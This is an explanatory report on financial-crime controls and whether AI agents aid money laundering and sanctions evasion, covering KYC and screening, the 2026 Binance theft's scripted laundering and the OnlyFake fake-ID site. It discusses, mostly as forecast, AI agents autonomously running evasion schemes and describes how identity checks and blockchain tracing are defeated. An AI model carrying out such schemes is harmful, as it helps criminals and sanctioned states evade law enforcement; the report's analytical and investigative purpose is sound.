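# AI agents and the evasion of money laundering controls and sanctions screening

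## How financial surveillance works and where an AI agent could enter it

Money laundering disguises the criminal origin of money so that someone can spend it. Sanctions evasion overlaps with it, but the money may come from an ordinary sale of oil or machine parts. It belongs to a person, firm or state that others are forbidden to deal with, so the owner has to hide behind someone else. Governments leave most of the work of catching both to private firms. Banks, payment companies and crypto exchanges must find out who their customers are, watch what those customers do, report suspicions to the authorities and refuse to deal with anyone on an official list.

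The rules are similar across countries because most of them come from the same standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, writes recommendations that countries turn into national law. Its remit expanded to include terrorist financing in 2001 and proliferation financing, meaning money for weapons of mass destruction, in 2008. In the United States, the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers it.

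### One payment through the controls

Suppose a nurse in Ohio opens a bank account and, some months later, sends $5,000 to a cousin in Portugal.

Before any money moves, the bank must run its "know your customer" checks, or KYC. FATF's standards require these checks to rest on "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources". In practice, the nurse provides a passport or driving licence and, if applying by phone, a picture or video of their face. Software compares the face with the document and runs a liveness test to try to confirm that the camera is pointing at a living person and not at a photo, a mask or a deepfake. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a survey of emerging risks, lists the growing reliance on face and video checks first among the reasons why deepfakes matter to banks. KYC continues after the account opens, since the bank has to keep its information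 about the customer up to date.

If the customer is a company, the bank has to look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in August 2026 FinCEN ended US companies' duty to report their beneficial owners to the government. A month later, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that FinCEN was preparing a rule on what banks must establish about clients and their owners. Because the government's register holds less information, identifying owners depends more on what each bank can find out.

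Identity was already a weak point before generative AI. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) states that about 1.6 million reports from financial institutions in 2021, 42 percent of that year's total, were related to identity and covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so these figures roughly show the scale of the problem without it.

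Once the nurse's account is open, the bank begins transaction monitoring, an automatic search of payments for suspicious patterns. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, Arnold (2026) describes the traditional systems as rule-based, meaning that they filter for fixed criteria such as a payment that reaches a reporting threshold. FATF lists more circumstantial warning signs: rapid payments to newly opened accounts, withdrawals straight after a deposit, an internet address that does not fit the customer's profile, and several supposedly separate parties using the same device. Some of these signs point to money mules, people whose accounts pass on someone else's illicit money. Others point to structuring, the offence of splitting payments so that each stays below the amount that triggers a report, which has its own body of law. The nurse's transfer probably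 won't trigger an alert, but many innocent payments do, and some banks now use machine learning to reduce the number of false alarms that staff must read.

When an analyst cannot explain an alert, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit (other countries have their own). A report is not an accusation, and US law forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. The payment may well go through anyway, but investigators can use the report later to build a case. American regulators proposed in 2026 to let banks concentrate this effort on their riskier customers. Morrison Foerster writes that under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would pursue "significant or systemic" failures and spend less time on technical ones.

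Sanctions screening software compares the names of the sender, the recipient, the banks between them and any known owners with official lists. For crypto payments, it also compares wallet addresses. A true match stops the payment. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes the US lists, and its rules bind every US person, including software developers. Foreigners can also break these rules by causing a US person to break them. Screening is difficult because one name can have many spellings and a listed owner can hide behind an unlisted company.

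Finally, when the $5,000 leaves the bank, the "Travel Rule" requires the sender's details to go with it. In the United States the rule applies from $3,000, a threshold that dates from 1995. In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering it to $250 for transfers across the US border and stating explicitly that the rule covers crypto. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew the plan on 9 November 2026, after nearly 3,000 comments, some warning that people sending money home would turn to channels with less oversight.

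The international standard is moving the other way. FATF (2025) revised it so that the name, address and date of birth must accompany cross-border person-to-person payments above 1,000 dollars or euros, with effect by the end of 2030. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the duty runs from the institution that takes the sender's instruction to the one that holds the recipient's account or hands over the cash. FATF is not applying the revised text directly to crypto businesses.

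The Ohio bank ends up knowing the nurse fairly well and the cousin hardly at all, and the reverse is true of the Portuguese bank. When a scheme runs through a dozen institutions, each one sees only a fragment of it. Much of laundering consists of making sure that no fragment looks odd on its own.

### Placement, layering and integration

Textbooks divide money laundering into three stages. Placement brings criminal money into the financial system, as when a drug dealer's cash enters a bank mixed with a restaurant's takings. Layering moves the money repeatedly between accounts, companies and countries until the link to the crime is hard to follow. Integration returns it to its owner in a form that looks legitimate, such as a salary, a loan or the proceeds from selling a flat.

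In real schemes these stages overlap, and some schemes skip one. A thief who steals cryptocurrency has almost no placement to do, because the funds are already electronic. The thief mainly has to layer them and then turn the crypto into ordinary money through an exchange or a broker, a step called cash-out. A sanctioned oil exporter may have no crime to disguise at the outset, but uses layering methods to hide who is being paid.

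The division is useful here because the stages require different kinds of work. Placement and cash-out involve dealing with institutions that ask questions. Layering in crypto mostly involves sending many transactions in a sensible order, which computers could do long before language models existed.

### What a public blockchain shows

A blockchain is a shared ledger of transactions. On the large public ones, entries are permanent, and anyone can see which address sent funds, which received them, how much and when. The ledger does not record names. An address is a string of characters that anyone can generate without a company's permission, and one person can hold thousands. The industry calls a wallet unhosted when its owner keeps the keys and no firm stands in between.

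Blockchain forensics analysts try to identify the people and firms behind addresses. They group addresses that seem to have one owner, then tie the group to a person or firm with evidence from outside the ledger, such as exchange records or the IP addresses of devices. They also look for typical transaction patterns, such as the peel chain, in which a large sum moves through a long series of addresses and a small part is split off at each step, often to be sent to an exchange. The U.S. Department of the Treasury cautions that such tools often rely on probabilistic rules of thumb and can have gaps in coverage, and the firms it consulted use them only to supplement other checks. A tracing firm's attribution of a wallet is therefore an inference, though sometimes a very strong one. There are also too many transactions for any person to read. Nine large blockchains together carried 3.8 billion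 successful transactions a month in early 2025, almost twice as many as a year before.

Several services make the trail harder to follow, and all of them have lawful users.

A mixer pools many people's coins and pays them out again so that an observer cannot tell which payment came from whom. In a coinjoin, a form of mixing used in Bitcoin, several users combine their payments in one transaction. People use mixers to keep their wealth, business payments or donations private, and thieves use them to hide the source of stolen coins. A mixer that takes custody of its users' funds must register with FinCEN, keep records and report suspicious activity. In 2023 FinCEN proposed further duties for financial institutions whose transactions involved mixers. On 5 October, FinCEN (2026) withdrew that proposal and another on unhosted wallets, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda.

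A cross-chain bridge moves value from one blockchain to another. Typically the user deposits a coin on the first chain and receives an equivalent on the second, so an investigator has to match entries in two ledgers. A swap exchanges one crypto asset directly for another.

A stablecoin is a token tied to a currency, usually the dollar. Launderers use stablecoins even though the issuer can usually freeze them, which nobody can do with Bitcoin. The U.S. Department of the Treasury finds stablecoins especially in the last phase before cash-out, partly because the brokers who buy the coins prefer them. By its count, more than $37.4 billion in the two largest stablecoins has flowed out of over 50 bridges since May 2020, while about $1.6 billion came into the same bridges from mixers. The $37.4 billion includes lawful traffic, so the ratio of the two figures is not a rate of laundering. American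 regulators want to treat stablecoin issuers more like banks. Willkie's *FinCEN issues joint proposed rule to require stablecoin issuers to implement customer* (2026) summarises a June proposal that would require issuers to run their own customer identification programmes.

North Korean hackers have used all of these together. They stole at least $2.8 billion in crypto between January 2024 and September 2025, according to an international sanctions monitoring team. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says that after such thefts, the hackers tend to swap and mix the crypto, hold it for a time in wallets they control, then mix, bridge and swap it again before cashing out. Treasury does not mention AI in that description. Anyone who claims that AI was responsible for laundering the proceeds of a later theft has to explain what it added to a routine that already worked.

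### What an AI agent is, and what a script is

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it a goal and tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search a mailbox, query a database or submit a form. The agent takes a step, uses the result to choose the next one, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. A script, by contrast, follows steps its author fixed in advance. It can branch ("if the amount matches, mark as paid"), but only in ways the author thought of.

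Bookkeeping at a small firm shows how an agent differs from a script. Each month, the firm must match the payments in its bank statement to the invoices it has sent. A script can do most of this by comparing reference numbers and amounts. But if a customer pays three invoices in a single transfer, leaves out the reference and deducts something for a broken crate, the script just reports an unmatched payment. An agent with access to the firm's email could search for the customer's name, find the complaint about the crate, work out that the three invoices less the agreed deduction equal the sum received, and propose the match to the bookkeeper. Unlike the script, the agent could also present a wrong match as certain.

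Agents need ways to connect to other software, and Arnold points to two that are spreading in finance for ordinary business reasons. Application programming interfaces let programs exchange requests and data. The Model Context Protocol, a newer open standard, lets an agent connect to data sources without custom code for each. An agent could use the same connections whether it works for a legitimate treasurer or a launderer.

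The speed and volume of transfers are weak evidence that an AI agent was at work, because a script can also send thousands of transfers overnight, vary the amounts and wait random intervals between them. Better evidence is a step that needed language or judgement in a situation nobody had planned for, such as replying to a compliance officer who asks where the money came from. But a human could have written that reply too, so firm proof has to come from seized computers, logs, or the records of the company whose model the criminals used.

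An AI agent might help evaders open accounts, which requires documents and a consistent life story, and maintain networks of shell companies, whose directors, addresses and annual filings must agree with one another. Arnold argues that this paperwork constrains evaders today because few people do it and they make mistakes. Several errors in the registration of a ship, the *MT Koti*, once led UN investigators to evasion networks they had not known about. Software that kept every form consistent would remove such leads. Arnold also argues that a human network often falls apart when police arrest a key member, whereas an operator can restart or copy software.

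Both arguments are plausible, but even if they are right, many obstacles to evasion would remain. Arnold accepts that AI has so far changed only the speed and scale of evasion, not its methods, and that evaders will still need intermediaries, secrecy jurisdictions and opaque company structures. Somebody must also own the account that ultimately receives the money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury reports that financial institutions are themselves experimenting with language models to review cases and draft suspicious activity reports, and that compliance staff have used them to automate part of their sanctions checks.

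### AI-assisted and AI-enabled evasion

Arnold distinguishes between AI-assisted and AI-enabled evasion. In AI-assisted evasion, models "aid discrete sanctions evasion activities", such as forging an invoice or writing a cover letter, while people run the scheme. In AI-enabled evasion, models "act autonomously over entire sanctions evasion schemes". A person might set the objective, such as moving money from a sanctioned company to an offshore account with little risk of detection, and the agents would do the rest.

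That wording comes from the paper's introduction. A later chapter uses a looser definition, which counts as AI-enabled any strategic use of AI to drive evasion "through automation and scalability". This would include a workshop that used AI to produce ten thousand fake invoices a day, even if humans made every decision about what to do with them. The stricter wording is more useful because it covers only what would be new.

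The paper's evidence is thinner than its summary suggests. Arnold did the research between June and November 2025, with funding from the US State Department, and relied mainly on interviews with AI experts, informal conversations, official reports and existing literature. The forecasts assume that the use of AI keeps rising. These limits don't make the paper wrong, and interviews are a sensible way to start when the people with first-hand knowledge are hiding. But the paper doesn't count cases or cover what models released in 2026 have made possible. It is also inconsistent about current use. The executive summary describes proliferators as already "beginning to use" AI to probe screening systems for weaknesses, while the relevant chapter discusses only what such AI "could feasibly" do. The paper also discusses autonomous agents in the conditional, as a next-generation threat. Its firmest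 examples of present use, such as North Korean IT workers with AI-written résumés and live deepfakes in job interviews, all involve AI assisting people rather than acting autonomously.

What a case is evidence for depends on whether a language model was used, for which step, and whether the scheme would have worked without it.

Arnold cites the deepfake fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, criminals staged a video call with AI-generated versions of the firm's senior officers, and an employee in Hong Kong sent them nearly $27 million. The reports describe AI that generated faces and voices, but they do not establish that a language model took part. The criminals used the AI for the fraud itself, and the case does not show how they laundered the proceeds. Whether the fraud needed AI is harder to judge. Swindlers posed as company bosses by email for years before deepfakes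 existed, so this type of scheme works without AI, but this employee might not have believed an email.

A claim can also fail at the first question. Arnold writes that AI-powered systems can analyze blockchain patterns in real time and adjust how they mix coins to escape detection, but names no theft or network in which such a system has run. The claim may well be right about what is technically possible, but without a specific case the other two questions can't be answered.

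Answering the third question usually requires a comparison with what people managed earlier, and there are many earlier cases. The Soviet Union falsified shipping papers in the 1970s to get Western technology. A North Korean national ran hotels and casinos in Cambodia on fake passports, and North Korea laundered the Bitcoin ransoms from its 2017 WannaCry attack through a series of exchanges. "It would have worked anyway" will therefore often be the right answer about a single forged document or chain of transfers. It is a weaker answer about ten thousand of them, because the cost of skilled human labour may have kept the numbers down.

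## The 2026 Binance theft and its automated laundering

On the evening of 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in the largest crypto theft on record. Over the next four days, the thieves spread part of the money across some 12,000 wallets, much faster than people could have done by hand. This speed raised the question of whether an AI agent was running the operation. Elliptic, a British firm that traces cryptocurrency, concluded that the thieves were probably using a script overseen by people. That conclusion is mostly well founded but covers only part of the laundering.

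### The theft and who carried it out

*North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026), by TRM Labs, another tracing firm, puts the loss at about $6.36 billion on ten blockchains. Elliptic counted $6.43 billion on eleven, according to *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), a Taiwanese article in 品傳媒 that summarises the firm's report of 2 November. The extra blockchain or slightly different prices could explain the difference of about 1 percent. Most of the money left within about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), although Elliptic's timeline of the theft runs to almost four hours.

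TRM Labs writes that the evidence points to a compromise of the signing infrastructure of Binance's hot wallets. An exchange keeps hot wallets connected to the internet so that it can pay customers quickly, and the signing infrastructure approves each payment with a secret key. Whoever controls it can send the money anywhere, and the blockchain will accept the payment as valid. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that Binance first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and then found "additional points of breach". The attackers also used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went. This makes it harder to establish whether they used AI, because firm proof that criminals used a language model usually has to come from their machines and logs.

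Over the following weekend, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI also blames the group for the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit and the theft of nearly $300 million from the crypto company KelpDAO in April 2026. North Korea denies involvement. In *It's always North Korea*, White (2026) recalls calling North Korean involvement "very likely" within hours, before the tracing firms had commented, simply because the country is behind almost every crypto theft of this size. The tracing firm Chainalysis attributes almost 90 percent of 2026's losses from crypto hacks to North Korea. Such base rates are a reasonable starting point, but they rest on earlier attributions by the same few firms and agencies, so they support the FBI's finding less than an independent source would.

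Binance stopped deposits and withdrawals, reopened on 1 November and drew on its reserves to cover the loss. Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that the exchange announced on 12 November that it had replaced all the stolen assets.

### Why issuers could freeze some of the money

About 54 percent of the stolen funds, $3.46 billion, were in stablecoins, mainly Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Each is a program on a blockchain that keeps a list of who holds how much. The issuer, which wrote the program, can put any address on a blocklist. Transfers from that address then fail, so the holder can't spend the tokens, though they remain publicly visible.

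Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. Thousands of independently run computers apply the same rules to every payment, and those rules require only that the sender has the funds and has signed with the right key, even if the key was stolen. The authorities' main opportunity to stop stolen coins comes later, if the coins reach a business that holds them for customers, such as an exchange, because that business can refuse to pay them out.

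Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, for a total of about $1.8 billion. Elliptic estimates that the thieves exchanged about $786 million in stablecoins for other assets before the freezes took effect, including more than $700 million in USDT. Circle froze all the stolen USDC before the thieves had exchanged any, even though it acted after Tether, so the order in which the thieves exchanged the tokens seems to have mattered as much as the issuers' speed.

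Most of the freezing was over within days. White puts the frozen amount at about $2.4 billion on 30 October, and Elliptic counted $2.85 billion, or 44 percent of the total, on 2 November. Three weeks later, the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gave a figure of over $2.9 billion, which includes money that the authorities had seized or returned as well as money still frozen.

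Freezing the money doesn't return it to anyone. The government usually files a claim of forfeiture next, and a judge decides who has a legitimate claim to the funds, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). On 12 November the Justice Department said it had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, and on 23 November it announced an action to forfeit more than $1.1 billion. The Korea Daily's *Binance Hack* (2026) gives the latter amount as $1.15 billion in USDC. That is much more than the USDC Circle froze on the first night, so either later freezes added to it or one of the reports is wrong about the token. As of 22 November, Binance had not confirmed how much it had received back, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

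### The comparison with Bybit

TraderTraitor took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in February 2025. In early March, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 3 percent of the money had been frozen. The higher share frozen after the Binance theft does not necessarily mean that the industry became about fifteen times better at stopping stolen money in under two years.

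The kind of asset stolen explains most of the difference. Reuters reported at the time that the Bybit hacker gained control of an ether wallet and transferred its holdings. Even if Tether and Circle had been watching from the start, they would have had none of their own tokens to freeze.

Elliptic's figures for Binance allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. After the thieves exchanged $786 million in stablecoins, about $2.67 billion in stablecoins remained. If the issuers froze all of that, only about $180 million of the $2.85 billion frozen or seized came from other assets, which were the stolen bitcoin, ether and other coins plus whatever the thieves had bought with the stablecoins. Those assets were worth about $3.76 billion, so just under 5 percent of their value was frozen or seized. For a theft of only such assets, the share would have been close to Bybit's 3 percent.

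On this estimate, nearly all of the gap between 3 and 44 percent comes from what the thieves happened to find in the wallets. But the way the estimate is constructed favors this result. If some stablecoins escaped both the exchange and the freeze, the authorities and companies must have caught more than 5 percent of the other assets, and better cooperation would explain more of the gap. The estimate also doesn't show how much the issuers would have frozen if they had been slow. The Secret Service says it began identifying and freezing funds within minutes of the hack, and an issuer that took until the next morning might have found little left to freeze.

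### How investigators followed 12,000 wallets

The theft was easy to start tracing because the first addresses were known to belong to Binance. Investigators could list every address that received money from them, then every address that those addresses paid, and so on. On 31 October the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked the industry to block transactions with those addresses or derived from them. TRM Labs alerted its partners through a network it runs for that purpose.

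The main difficulty was the number of transactions. By the morning of 2 November, Elliptic had counted more than 40,000. That was roughly one every seven or eight seconds since the theft began, with a new wallet appearing about every 25 seconds. About 32,000 of the transactions were on the Tron blockchain, where the thieves had spread money over about 7,700 addresses. At the peak they made about 1,300 transfers there in an hour, and each dollar moved about nine times on average.

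A public ledger records every transfer, so tracing software can follow a dollar through nine of them about as easily as a script can make them. The transfers do make screening less effective. A company may check an address against the FBI's list, find nothing and accept the customer, and the same address may receive stolen money that afternoon. Elliptic warned that "one-off checks and static lists won't catch it", so companies have to check again after accepting a customer.

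Tracing funds across a bridge takes extra work because analysts must match entries in two ledgers by comparing amounts and times. By 2 November the thieves had bridged at least $147 million out of Tron.

The number of wallets exaggerates how much money was moving. The 7,700 Tron addresses together held about 685 million of Tron's own coins, worth roughly $200 million at November prices. Nine addresses held 89 percent of the ether and had been inactive since 30 October. The 18,270 stolen bitcoin had gone into 19 addresses on the first day and stayed there. In early November, Elliptic could still locate about $3.24 billion in addresses linked to the theft, but nobody could freeze most of it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division quoted by Greig, thought it sounded as though about half the stolen money had moved so many times that recovering more would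 be incredibly difficult, which was too pessimistic about how much could be traced at that time.

### A script, an agent, or a script that an AI wrote

According to 品傳媒's summary of Elliptic's report, the firm found fixed time intervals between transactions, preset amounts, blind retries after failures, new techniques introduced in stages several hours apart, and a pattern of pauses that resembled human working hours. Elliptic concluded that this was conventional automation and that there was no evidence of AI agents making decisions, as Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) also reports. Tom Robinson, Elliptic's co-founder, described the laundering as "on autopilot" and thought it was likely automated with human oversight.

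The blind retries are the best of these signs. A crypto payment can fail because the sender offered too small a fee, because the price moved, or because an exchange service didn't have enough of the wanted coin. An AI agent would normally read the error message and change something, which is the main reason to use an agent. The Binance launderers' software retried without changing anything. Agents sometimes get stuck repeating a failed step, so one such episode would prove little, but a regular pattern fits a script much better.

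The fixed intervals and preset amounts show that a timer and a list of sums controlled the transfers, but an agent might well have set up the timer. Having an agent reason about each of 40,000 payments would be slow and expensive. It would make more sense for the agent to write a script, start it, and check on it occasionally, and the payments would be just as regular.

The regularity is also slightly odd, because even a simple script can randomize amounts and waiting times, which would have made the wallets harder to group together. The operators either didn't do this or didn't do it enough to fool Elliptic. Perhaps they cared more about speed than concealment at this stage and expected to hide the funds in later steps.

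The timing of changes in the pattern suggests that people were making the decisions. New techniques appeared hours apart, which is about what one would expect if people looked at the results, edited the program and restarted it. An agent in charge could have responded to an obstacle within minutes. The pauses also suggest human involvement, since software doesn't need rest, but they show only that the operation depended on people at some points. There would also have been pauses if an agent had proposed each change and a person had to approve it, or if the launderers were waiting for a broker to open.

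Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, described procedures that were "already in place" and that started the next phase of laundering when a wallet received funds or when liquidity became available, meaning that enough of the wanted coin was on offer. A script can do this with a single condition that tells it to buy when there is enough to buy, although an outside observer could take the apparent response to the market for intelligence. The script's programmer only had to anticipate the situation, and North Korea's programmers had had nearly a decade of laundering stolen crypto to learn which situations arise.

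Together, the signs are strong evidence that a script carried out the transfers and fairly good evidence that no agent was choosing tactics from hour to hour, but they don't show who wrote the script.

A script written with the help of a language model would look no different on the blockchain. The ledger records payments, and the same code produces the same payments whether a programmer or a model wrote it. Crude retries don't count against AI authorship, because repeating a failed request without reading the error is a common shortcut that models take too. It would not be surprising if North Korean programmers used coding models, as programmers elsewhere do.

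If a model did help write the code, this would be AI-assisted evasion in Arnold's sense, but it would be hard to argue that the scheme depended on the model's help. TraderTraitor had already laundered funds in a similar way, on a smaller scale, when coding agents were much weaker. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, the FBI said that the group was "proceeding rapidly" and had already dispersed assets across thousands of addresses on multiple blockchains.

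### Bridges and coinjoins in November

Elliptic found that, as of 7 November, the stolen bitcoin and the main ether holdings were still where the thieves had put them, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). By then the thieves had converted about $175 million of other assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. The large holdings began to move later that month.

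The thieves had put only about 28 bitcoin through coinjoins by 2 November. By 20 November they had mixed at least 2,310, worth $149 million, with about 90 percent of that in the previous four days, according to CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). CoinLab also reports that 488,000 ether had moved by then. The number of mixed coins is very close to the number the thieves had bought by 7 November, so they may have mixed the bought bitcoin first and left the stolen bitcoin alone, though the match could be a coincidence.

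The latest figures come from *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a late-November Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million had passed through a decentralised exchange that swaps coins between blockchains, though Elliptic cautioned that some of the money might have gone through more than once. Elliptic estimated that $342 million had moved through a coinjoin service, more than double the figure a week earlier. The two sums can't be added because the same money may have gone through both services.

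The FBI had asked the people who run the decentralised exchange to block the thieves' addresses. According to its website, the exchange doesn't censor transactions or carry out KYC checks. TRM Labs estimates that it earned up to $1 million in fees from the launderers' swaps. A co-founder argued that 98 percent of its trading served people's financial freedom, and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. Greig reports that by 2 November several platforms had argued that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone from transacting. The extent to which the people behind such software are legally responsible is still in dispute.

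Coinjoins hindered tracing more than the thousands of wallets did. Analysts can see stolen coins enter a coinjoin, which is how Elliptic can put a figure on them. But the ledger alone doesn't show which of the coins that come out belong to the thieves, so from then on analysts have to work with probabilities. The mixed sum was still small compared with the amount they could trace. Radar Digital put the amount still in wallets linked to the attack at $2.35 billion on 22 November, down from Elliptic's figure of $3.24 billion on 2 November. Part of that fall reflects lower prices rather than coins leaving the wallets. Judging by the dollar values attached to the mixed coins, bitcoin lost nearly a fifth of its price between 2 and 20 November.

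### The claim that AI adjusts mixing in real time

Arnold's claim that AI systems can adjust coin mixing in real time is one of the RUSI paper's main findings. A later chapter describes how such systems would vary the size, timing and paths of transactions and the number of wallets in between, getting steadily better at hiding. If that were already normal practice, one would expect some sign of it in the largest theft ever, carried out by one of the most experienced groups in the field.

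Arnold expects AI to vary the amounts and intervals, among other things, but in the first four days both were preset. The paths did change, but in steps several hours apart.

Arnold also predicts that AI could move stolen money through thousands or tens of thousands of small transactions across a large network of wallets, too fast for institutions to respond. The laundering after the Binance theft roughly fit this description and reached the predicted scale, but a script did it without AI.

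The case only partly tests the claim about mixing. The signs of a script that Elliptic listed on 2 November come from a period when the thieves had mixed only 28 bitcoin, so they don't show how the launderers ran the coinjoins later in the month, when the sums became large. Arnold also says that AI systems *can* do this, and one group's failure to use them doesn't refute that.

The paper offers little evidence for the claim, though. The passage has two footnotes. One cites a Secret Service advisory to support the explanation of what a mixer is. The other, on how AI makes tracing harder, cites a TRM Labs blog post whose title is about the scale and speed of crypto fraud rather than mixing. The post is dated 23 February 2026, eleven days after Arnold submitted the paper, so the reference must have been added during editing and can't be the original basis for the claim. The claim is also stronger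 in the executive summary, where launderers simply evade detection, than in the chapter, where adjusting the mix helps them "more effectively evade" it. The claim is best read as a forecast about what AI could do.

It is also unclear how much such a system would have helped the thieves in the Binance case. They lost 44 percent of the money to freezes, nearly all in the first days and much of it in the first 40 minutes, before any mixing. Better mixing could not have saved that money. It might help hide the bitcoin from analysts, but coinjoins already do much of that with ordinary software.

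### Who was moving the money

The people moving the funds, called "the thieves" above, may not be the ones who stole them. Michael Barnhart, who researches state-backed hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig's publication that TraderTraitor routinely hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. On this view, analysts who think they are watching North Korea "are actually just watching Chinese launderers at work".

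Elliptic was more cautious, judging that North Korea very probably still held the money that had not moved. It said the part already being laundered might have passed to Chinese underground networks, but that blockchain data could not confirm this. The two views are compatible for the money being moved, but differ over the large sums that lay still for weeks. A partial handover fits the record better, because if TraderTraitor had sold everything at once, the buyers would have held more than $2 billion in bitcoin and ether while the price fell, which seems odd for professional launderers.

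The working-hours pauses don't help distinguish operators in North Korea from operators in China, because Pyongyang is only an hour ahead of Beijing. A handover between operators would also normally leave no trace on the ledger, because giving someone the key to a wallet involves no transaction. A change in software, services or timing might reveal a handover, and new techniques did appear every few hours. Elliptic interpreted those as updates to a program, but they could also be the work of several crews.

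A handover matters for the question of AI because there may be more than one operator, and a finding that one crew used a plain script wouldn't show that the next crew did. It also leaves the hardest part of the job to people who rely mainly on their contacts. Elliptic expects that after the coinjoins the launderers will need other services, such as an over-the-counter broker (a dealer who trades large amounts privately), before they can spend the money. Ari Redbord, TRM Labs' head of policy, told Reuters that the laundering could take months or even years, and that North Korea doesn't need to get much of the money out for the theft to be profitable. The whole sum is about a sixth of the country's estimated annual output. At the end of November, most of the unfrozen money had yet to reach a broker.

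## Fake identity documents and the checks at account opening

To cash out, a launderer usually needs an account at an exchange, and the exchange checks the identity of the person opening it. Launderers have passed this check thousands of times, some with generated images of passports and others with identities they stole or bought from real people.

### What a remote identity check tests

When a customer opens an account on a phone, the bank sees only a picture of the driving licence. Software checks whether the layout and lettering match the genuine design, whether the printed details match the barcode or machine-readable lines, and whether someone has edited the image. A passport's machine-readable lines also contain check digits, calculated from the other characters by a published formula, which expose typing errors and careless forgeries. The details on a careful forgery are consistent,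 though, and nobody can feel the plastic in a still picture or tilt the card to see the hologram change. Both image generators and ordinary editing software can defeat these checks.

A forger who supplies both the document's portrait and the selfie can make them match, so a match doesn't mean that any government issued a document with that face on it.

The liveness test is meant to catch such a forger. Some systems ask the customer to turn their head, while others only analyse the video. An attacker may hold a mask or a screen up to the camera, or try to replace the camera feed with a prepared video. Deepfake video is mainly a threat when the feed is replaced, because the app then receives a moving face that doesn't belong to anyone in front of the camera.

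Generated pictures and text don't change what the bank learns from the device, such as whether other accounts use the same phone. Finally, the bank compares the applicant's details with outside records, such as those of credit bureaus and government agencies. A generated licence doesn't create a credit history, so a fraudster has good reason to combine a false picture with a real person's name and number.

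Someone who agrees to open an account for a launderer can pass all of these tests without faking anything.

### OnlyFake

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of identity documents that had never existed. It offered driving licences for all fifty US states, US passports and passport cards, Social Security cards, and passports of about 56 other countries, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Customers could choose an image that looked like a flat scan or one that looked like a photo of the document on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency, could order up to 1,000 documents at once, and generated at least 10,000 between about 2021 and 2024. The prosecutors describe the charges as among the first for identity documents that exist only as digital images.

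The figures for the site's income don't quite fit together. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) gives the price as $15 a document, so the 10,000 documents that prosecutors gave as a minimum for three years would have brought in no more than $150,000. Yet Yurii Nazarenko, the Ukrainian who ran the site, agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as its proceeds. Perhaps the site made many more documents than the prosecutors could count (it would have taken 80,000 at full price), or the cryptocurrency rose in value after customers paid it. Nazarenko advertised a capacity of up to 20,000 documents a day, according to *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a post on the industry blog Frank on Fraud. At that rate, the site could have made the prosecutors' three-year minimum in half a day.

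Nazarenko told Cox that he began by editing passport scans by hand in his grandfather's apartment, and that a single good one could take a week. He then made templates, then a website that filled in the customer's details automatically, and he added generative AI once it became widely available. Antipov (2026) writes in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian summary of the interview, that neural networks produced the faces and backgrounds.

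By this account, a script removed most of the labour by putting names and dates into fixed places, and AI then made the result look more like a snapshot. The site took its first payments in about 2021, before image generators were in general use, so it probably sold documents without them at first. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI, but *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti based on court papers, states that US investigators described the site as using it. There is no sign that the operation used a language model. According to Frank on Fraud, the indictment describes an undercover FBI agent getting advice on exchanges' identity checks from a customer service representative.

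The site became famous before the FBI made its first known purchase. In February 2024 Cox bought a fake British passport there and used it to pass a crypto exchange's identity check on the first try. According to Antipov, former employees of the exchange said it tightened its checks afterwards. That month, UN experts wrote to Nazarenko that North Korean IT workers were using the site's documents, but he refused to give the experts the information they wanted. He had already destroyed his laptop because he feared arrest.

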